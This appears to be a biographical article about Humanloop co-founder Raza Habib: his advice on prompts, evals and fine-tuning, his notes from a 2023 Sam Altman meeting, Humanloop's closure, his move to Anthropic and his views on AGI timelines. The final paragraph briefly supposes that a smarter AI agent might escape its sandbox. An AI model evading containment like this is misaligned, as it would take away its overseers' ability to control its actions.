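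By June 2025 Habib was planning to automate part of this work. He said that Humanloop's heaviest users spent about ten hours a week adjusting prompts and other settings. His team had a prototype that proposed changes, ran the evals, looked for the cause of each failure and tried again until the score improved. He expected it to take over a large fraction of those adjustments and said it outperformed the best methods his team could find in the academic literature, though he gave no figures. It would still need experts to say which outputs were good, so if he was right, experts will be needed to judge outputs for longer than they are needed to write prompts. Humanloop's platform closed that September, so its customers had little time to test his prediction.

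### From fine-tuning to prompting first

Habib's advice on fine-tuning changed more than his other views. In the Y Combinator interview, published on 6 March 2023, he presented fine-tuning as one of the main ways to make a product stand out, because everyone had access to the same base models but a company could train one on its own emails or its customers' corrections. He also credited fine-tuning with turning a model that had attracted little attention into ChatGPT, which gained a million users in five days.

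That spring, Habib told The Cognitive Revolution that few of his customers fine-tuned models. He said most could still improve their results by rewriting the prompt, which took minutes, and he advised people to try the simplest method first. Even so, he predicted "a lot more fine tuning in the near future", which he considered a contrarian view. He expected companies to want cheaper models or models that kept their data private. One founder had already fine-tuned a model to write software tests fairly reliably, using 50 examples he had written by hand.

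The prediction did not come true among Humanloop's customers. In his Alation interview, probably from late 2024, Habib said that most of them used OpenAI's models, a large minority used Anthropic's, and only a small minority did custom fine-tuning. He now recommended starting with the most powerful model and getting as much as possible out of the prompt. A team can change a prompt and see the effect at once, whereas updating a fine-tuned model usually means retraining from the base model.

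He still saw two good uses for fine-tuning. One was teaching a style that is easier to show than to describe, such as a tone of voice. The other was cutting costs and delays by training a small model on the outputs of a large one that already does the job well.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if OpenAI's fine-tuning is distinguished from fine-tuning by customers. OpenAI fine-tuned its models to follow instructions, which made prompts effective enough that most customers could skip fine-tuning of their own. Habib's praise for what fine-tuning had done for ChatGPT was justified, but it was a poor guide to what a typical company should do first.

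### Four components and the loop around them

In the conference talk *Real ROI*, Habib (2024) broke a language-model application down into a base model, a prompt, a way of selecting data, and optional function calls, which let the model use other software. In the furniture shop's assistant, the selected data are the order record and returns policy, and a function call might book a collection. He advised teams to improve these components before adding anything more complicated.

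The advice has a practical basis. If a developer knows exactly what text the model received, she can work out whether it had enough information to answer. Habib complained to MLOps Community that many popular frameworks for building agents add hidden prompts of their own, which makes this impossible. (An agent is an application in which the model chooses its own next steps.)

Agents are also the hardest test of the four-part description. At the 2025 AI Engineer conference, another speaker contrasted two designs for an assistant. In one, the model sorts each message into a fixed category, and the category determines what happens next. In the other, the model gets a set of tools and decides how to complete the request.

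By 2026, agents of the second type often work for hours and in teams. They still use all four of Habib's components, but his description fits a single call to a model better than a long series of calls. An agent also needs a record of what it has done, limits on what it may change, a rule for when to stop and a way to notice its mistakes.

Habib told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that mistakes compound over the steps of a task. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, a 20-step task succeeds only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Customers told him that their agents worked about 80% of the time, which was not good enough to release. He did not expect reinforcement learning alone to solve the problem, and thought agents would need some way to check their work and try again.

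Suppose such a check catches 80% of failed steps, never rejects a good one, and lets the agent retry once with the same 90% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972, and the whole 20-step task with probability 0.972²⁰, or about 57%. The model, prompt, data and functions haven't changed, so nearly all the improvement comes from the loop around them, which the four-part list leaves out.

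By November 2024, Humanloop's product had gone beyond the list by adding "flows", which recorded every step of an application so that developers could trace a failure to its source. In June 2025, Habib said that testing agents was much harder than testing simpler systems, because an agent can take so many paths. An agent may also ask a user questions or call another company's software, so a test has to simulate both. His advice to start simple is still good, but his description of an application needs a fifth part for the loop.

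### Customers, funding and a podcast

Humanloop's customers in 2022 were mostly startups building writing assistants. Larger companies followed after ChatGPT's release, and by early 2023 Habib was getting messages from chief technology officers who had been working on secret side projects with two or three engineers. In September 2023, he announced a free tier because small companies had complained about the price. LangChain, whose framework many developers used to build language model applications, had just released a competing tool for managing prompts. Habib said that many companies did not use LangChain, and that Humanloop was aimed at larger teams in which engineers worked with other specialists.

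His accounts of the payroll company Gusto give the fullest picture of how a customer used the product. Gusto's first AI feature, which was live within weeks, drafted job advertisements and accounted for differences between US states, such as whether employers must publish the salary. Gusto at first encouraged teams across the company to build such features, but this mostly led to small improvements, so it set up a central AI team to look for bigger ones. It then built an assistant for its support staff and another that helped accountants create payroll reports, a job that used to take an hour or two. Support staff reviewed the answers, and Gusto used their scores to decide which changes to keep.

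Duolingo used language models to provide conversation practice, assess those conversations and create course content. Filevine released about six AI products in a year and a half, and Habib thought they were bringing in tens of millions of dollars. He also named Vanta, which sells software for security compliance, as an early customer, but did not say what it built. Humanloop in turn used Vanta's software to prepare for a security audit.

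In November 2024, Habib announced in *Humanloop is moving to General Availability* that the whole platform was open to companies. Hayes wrote in *A look back at 2024* that the platform was processing millions of model calls a day from thousands of AI products. Those figures suggest heavy use, but they do not show how much customers paid or how many stayed.

Habib said Humanloop had raised $8 million in total. The seed round announced in 2022 accounts for $2.6 million of this. He also said its backers included the founders of the software companies Datadog and Segment.

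He also hosted a podcast, *High Agency*, to help people learn to build with language models. He told Alation that nobody had yet written the full playbook and that most teams were learning as they went. An early episode, *Why Your AI Product Needs Evals with Hamel Husain*, featured Husain, an AI consultant, and Shawn Wang, who had interviewed Habib for Latent Space. The podcast was partly marketing, since Humanloop sold a platform for running evals, but it also let Habib hear from other companies. In a later episode, he talked to Zach Lloyd, Warp's chief executive, about rebuilding the programmer's command line around AI.

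## The Altman meeting, views on AI risk and the move to Anthropic

Most of Humanloop's customers built on OpenAI's models, so Habib had good reason to follow OpenAI's plans. In late May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Habib and about 20 other developers in London to discuss those plans. The following week, Habib published his notes on Humanloop's blog as *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*.

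When Fortune covered the notes on 5 June in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023), Humanloop had already replaced everything below the introduction with a notice attributing the removal to a request from OpenAI. An internet archive had saved a copy, which developers were sharing. Habib told The Post that someone at OpenAI had messaged him to say the company had meant the session to be off the record, and had apologised for not making that clear. He complied "because we're close partners and we want to support them".

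The meeting was a group discussion in which Altman answered developers' questions. Habib paraphrased him afterwards, with almost no direct quotation. Habib said that OpenAI objected to the publication of the notes and not to their accuracy, but they are still one attendee's account.

### What Altman reportedly told the developers

OpenAI did not have enough GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Developers complained that its programming interface was slow and unreliable, and Altman blamed most of this on the shortage. The shortage was also delaying two features that developers wanted.

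One was a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can handle at once. Most users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had a window of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI had announced a 32,000-token version in March, but few people had access to it. In a standard model, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the length, so a window four times as long needs 16 times as many comparisons. According to the notes, windows of 100,000 to 1 million tokens seemed plausible that year, but anything longer would take a research breakthrough.

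The other was fine-tuning for the newer models. OpenAI was not yet using efficient methods such as LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, a small LoRA correction might have about 65,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Without such a method, fine-tuning used more computing power than OpenAI had to spare.

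Altman's top priority for 2023 was a cheaper and faster GPT-4. He also planned an interface that would remember a conversation, so that developers would no longer pay to resend the whole history with each message. Image features would not be available to everyone until 2024.

Much of this came true. In November 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, which cost less than GPT-4 and had a 128,000-token window, along with an interface that stored conversations. The million-token window did not arrive until April 2025. The GPU shortage also continued, and in February 2025 Slashdot, a technology news site, carried Altman's statement that OpenAI was out of GPUs.

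Altman's reassurance about competition proved less reliable. Several developers worried that OpenAI would launch competing products. Altman replied that it would release no products beyond ChatGPT, which Kahn took to mean no other consumer products. But OpenAI later launched Sora, a separate app for making videos. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that the company then decided to close the app, which its employees had called a drag on computing resources.

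Altman had also said there were many uses of GPT models that OpenAI would not pursue. This claim is harder to check, but OpenAI did move closer to Humanloop's market. In March 2025 it released five tools for businesses building AI agents, according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*.

Altman wanted to regulate future models but thought it would be a big mistake to regulate or ban existing ones, which he did not consider dangerous. He also said OpenAI was considering making GPT-3 open source, though he doubted many people could run it. Habib reported these opinions without adding his own.

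### Habib's conclusion about scaling

Habib's own view appears at the end of the notes. Altman had told the group that larger models were still improving as the scaling laws predicted. These are formulas, fitted to past results, that relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Altman expected OpenAI's models to double or triple in size each year. (Kahn's article left out "each year", which turned a forecast of steady growth into a limit of two or three times the size of GPT-4.)

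From this, Habib argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was probably closer than many people thought. If existing methods contain most of what AGI needs, the remaining work is to apply them on a larger scale. Evidence that scaling still works then suggests that AGI will arrive sooner.

The argument leaves out the slower growth that Altman had just described. According to the notes, OpenAI's models had become millions of times bigger in a few years. Another millionfold increase would take almost 13 years if their size tripled each year, and 20 if it doubled. If scaling laws hold, AGI is therefore more likely to arrive eventually, but how soon depends on how fast companies can scale. Habib later added that companies can also scale other parts of training and find more efficient methods.

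### The team moves to Anthropic

Habib joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, two years after calling OpenAI a close partner. On 17 July 2025, Humanloop emailed its customers that it had "entered into a process to be acquired" and would close its platform on 8 September. A recipient, BillinghamJ, posted the email on Hacker News in *Tell HN*. On 13 August, Anthropic confirmed that it had hired Habib, Hayes, Burgess and most of their team.

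Bellan (2025), in *Anthropic nabs Humanloop team as competition for enterprise AI talent heats up*, reported that Anthropic hired around a dozen engineers and researchers besides the founders. Sifted's *Anthropic hires cofounders of AI startup HumanLoop* (2025) put the number at about ten employees. Y Combinator's startup directory lists Humanloop's team size as 14, and if that includes the three founders, Sifted's figure is probably closer.

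Anthropic told reporters that it had not bought Humanloop, its assets or its intellectual property. This makes the deal an acqui-hire, in which one company takes on another's staff without buying its product. Yet Humanloop's (2025) closure notice begins "Following our acquisition", and Y Combinator lists the company as "Acquired". Humanloop and Y Combinator may have used the word loosely, or there may be a payment or legal arrangement that neither Anthropic nor Humanloop has described.

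Customers had 53 days from the email to move. Humanloop stopped billing on 30 July, promised to discuss refunds with customers on yearly plans, and provided a tool to export prompts, test data, logs and evaluation results. In its migration guide, Humanloop attributed the short notice partly to "legal constraints", which it did not explain. After 8 September it deleted everything customers had left on the platform.

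Customers could export their records, but an application that fetched its prompt from Humanloop for every request would stop working on 8 September unless its developers changed the code first. They also had to convert the exported files for whatever replaced Humanloop. At least four competitors offered help in the Hacker News thread, and the founder of one of them, Agenta, wrote that Humanloop had established some of the field's standard practices.

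The investors' return is less clear. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays for the shares and the investors receive part of the price. In an acqui-hire, the new salaries and stock go to the employees, and the investors may be left holding shares in a company without a team. The hiring company sometimes also pays the startup for a licence or a release from legal claims, for example.

Neither Anthropic nor Humanloop has disclosed whether Anthropic paid the company anything. Humanloop had raised about $8 million, and its share terms are not public. Startup investors often have the right to get their money back before founders receive anything for their shares. If Humanloop's investors had that right, a payment of, say, $5 million would all go to them.

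BusinessCloud quoted an executive at another company who thought the investors now owned "an empty shell". A second executive feared that such deals would make it harder for founders to raise money. BusinessCloud found no sign that Humanloop's own investors were unhappy. A partner at AlbionVC publicly congratulated the founders, though an investor who hopes to back them again would have reason to do so even if the return were poor.

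### Two meanings of "safe"

In its announcement, Humanloop described its mission as "the safe and rapid adoption of AI" and called Anthropic the ideal place to increase its impact. Habib said in a statement that the founders had always wanted to help developers build applications "safely and effectively", and that Anthropic's commitment to safety research matched this vision.

For Humanloop's customers, a safe application was one that dependably gave correct answers and followed the company's rules. At Anthropic, AI safety also means preventing catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that people can no longer control. A shop's email assistant could get every refund right and still run on a model that poses such risks.

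Habib's description of Humanloop's tools fits the first meaning, and his praise for Anthropic's research at least partly concerns the second. He did not explain how the two are connected. On LinkedIn he came closer to the second meaning when he praised Anthropic's staff as "conscious of the stakes at play", but he did not say what the stakes were.

Brad Abrams, who led product work on Anthropic's API, said the team's experience in "AI tooling and evaluation" would help with both AI safety and building useful systems. This is plausible, since tests for dangerous abilities also need repeatable runs, careful scoring and comparisons between versions. But Humanloop's customers had mostly tested whether their products worked, and safety testing also requires deciding which dangers to test for and what a good result proves.

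### Timelines and what would count as AGI

Habib gave a fuller account of why he joined Anthropic in *Will AI do your job*, a Fundrise podcast interview released on 25 March 2026. The host was Ben Miller, chief executive of Fundrise, an investment company that had been a Humanloop customer. Habib stressed that he was speaking for himself, not Anthropic. He said he had joined partly because he thought AI would probably transform society, and that trying to capture its benefits while reducing its dangers felt like the most important work there was.

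Habib began his doctorate sceptical about AGI and kept predicting that some achievement was years away, then saw it done with deep learning. By 2025 he thought he was convinced, but his estimate of the chance of transformative AI arriving soon rose further after he joined Anthropic, in large part because of the release of the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model. Employees of AI companies have a financial interest in such a view, although Habib had already argued for shorter timelines in 2023.

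Habib thinks AGI has no accepted definition and has become partly a marketing term. He would rather list economically valuable tasks and test whether AI can do them. He also suggested borrowing from "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory that guarantees a small error with high probability. Applied to AGI, this might mean asking how likely AI is to do better than a human on a given task from all those a person can do at a computer. An AI would count as AGI if that probability were above an agreed threshold.

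This is close to an eval and has the same weak point, the choice of tasks. A system might pass at 95% if most of the tasks are short, but fail if the list gives more weight to projects that last for months.

Habib thought it "very plausible" that by the end of 2026 AI would do the whole job of a senior software engineer as well as any top engineer. He also expected that by then agents would handle long tasks that need judgement, and models would get better at learning from experience on the job. He thought the first signs of original problem-solving might appear too. He would not predict anything for 2027, but assumed that within 10 to 20 years machines would do all cognitive work at least as well as people.

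His main evidence was that forecasts based on scaling had held over about ten orders of magnitude. He described the returns as roughly a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's prediction error by about the same percentage. If that percentage is 10, five such increases, or 100,000 times the computing power, reduce the error by only 41%, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. Habib argued that, despite this apparent slowdown, small improvements late in training can bring large gains in ability. That may well be true, but it also means that no one can predict from the scaling law alone which abilities will appear or when.

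He still put "significant probability" on progress stalling. The scaling laws are observed patterns and could break, but he thought something outside AI was more likely to interrupt progress, such as a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips, or a lack of energy and data centres.

### Jobs, power and the case for acting early

Miller's 14-year-old son wanted to know which jobs AI would not take. Habib had no good answer beyond work whose value is largely social, such as professional sport. He worried more that AI could remove elites' need for ordinary people's labour, and with it part of the political power ordinary people have over elites.

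For this reason he was wary of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. People who depend entirely on the state for their income may find it hard to protest against it. He wanted AI companies to share their wealth with the rest of society and mentioned equity as one way, but said he had no worked-out proposal. Shares that people own outright would probably meet his objection better than a monthly payment, though a government could tax or seize those too. He praised the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth and the company's matching of employees' donations, but called this "nowhere near enough".

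Habib argued that politicians should act before they are certain that transformative AI is coming. Preparing for it would make them look foolish if it never arrived, but doing nothing could be catastrophic if it did. For example, if preparing costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, it is worthwhile on average once the chance of that loss is above 5%.

The argument works well for cheap measures, such as collecting data on how AI affects jobs, which Habib also wanted AI companies to publish. It is weaker for the "drastic action" he called for. If the forecast were wrong, large-scale redistribution could do harm well beyond embarrassment, and it would help only if the chosen policy worked. Habib saw his own role as helping politicians understand the technology and left the solutions to policy experts.

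Habib described the risk from AI as "genuine, very real", but the harms he discussed in the interview were lost jobs and concentrated power. These concerns go well beyond product reliability but differ from the loss of human control that many safety researchers fear. He came closest to discussing loss of control when he considered AI that improves itself. He said that progress currently depends on a few thousand good researchers, and he found it very hard to predict what would happen once AI could do their work. He did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was or how to prevent one.

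He also expected AI to bring large benefits in medicine and science, and he imagined everyone having an AI coach that would help them discover what they value and how to pursue it, as his best teachers had done for him.

### Work at Anthropic

Little of Habib's work at Anthropic is public. His title is member of technical staff, which AI companies give to engineers and researchers at many levels. The biography by AI Engineer mentions no papers or products from his time there, and the only talk it lists is from 2024. At the end of the Fundrise interview, Miller said Habib was working on a new product. Habib replied he was looking forward to talking about it but did not name it.

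His advice to developers in that interview does show a change in his thinking since 2023, when he warned that agents' mistakes compound over a long task. He now suggested that developers ask whether a much smarter model from six months in the future would improve their product at once or require them to rebuild it. A product that lets the model make only small decisions inside a fixed sequence of steps would need rebuilding. He therefore recommended letting agents direct more of the work, while limiting the data they can reach and running their code in an isolated environment, or sandbox.

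These limits address both meanings of "safe", because they contain an agent's ordinary mistakes and would also restrict one that was trying to do harm. But their strength depends on the sandbox, and the smarter model in Habib's test might also be better at escaping it.
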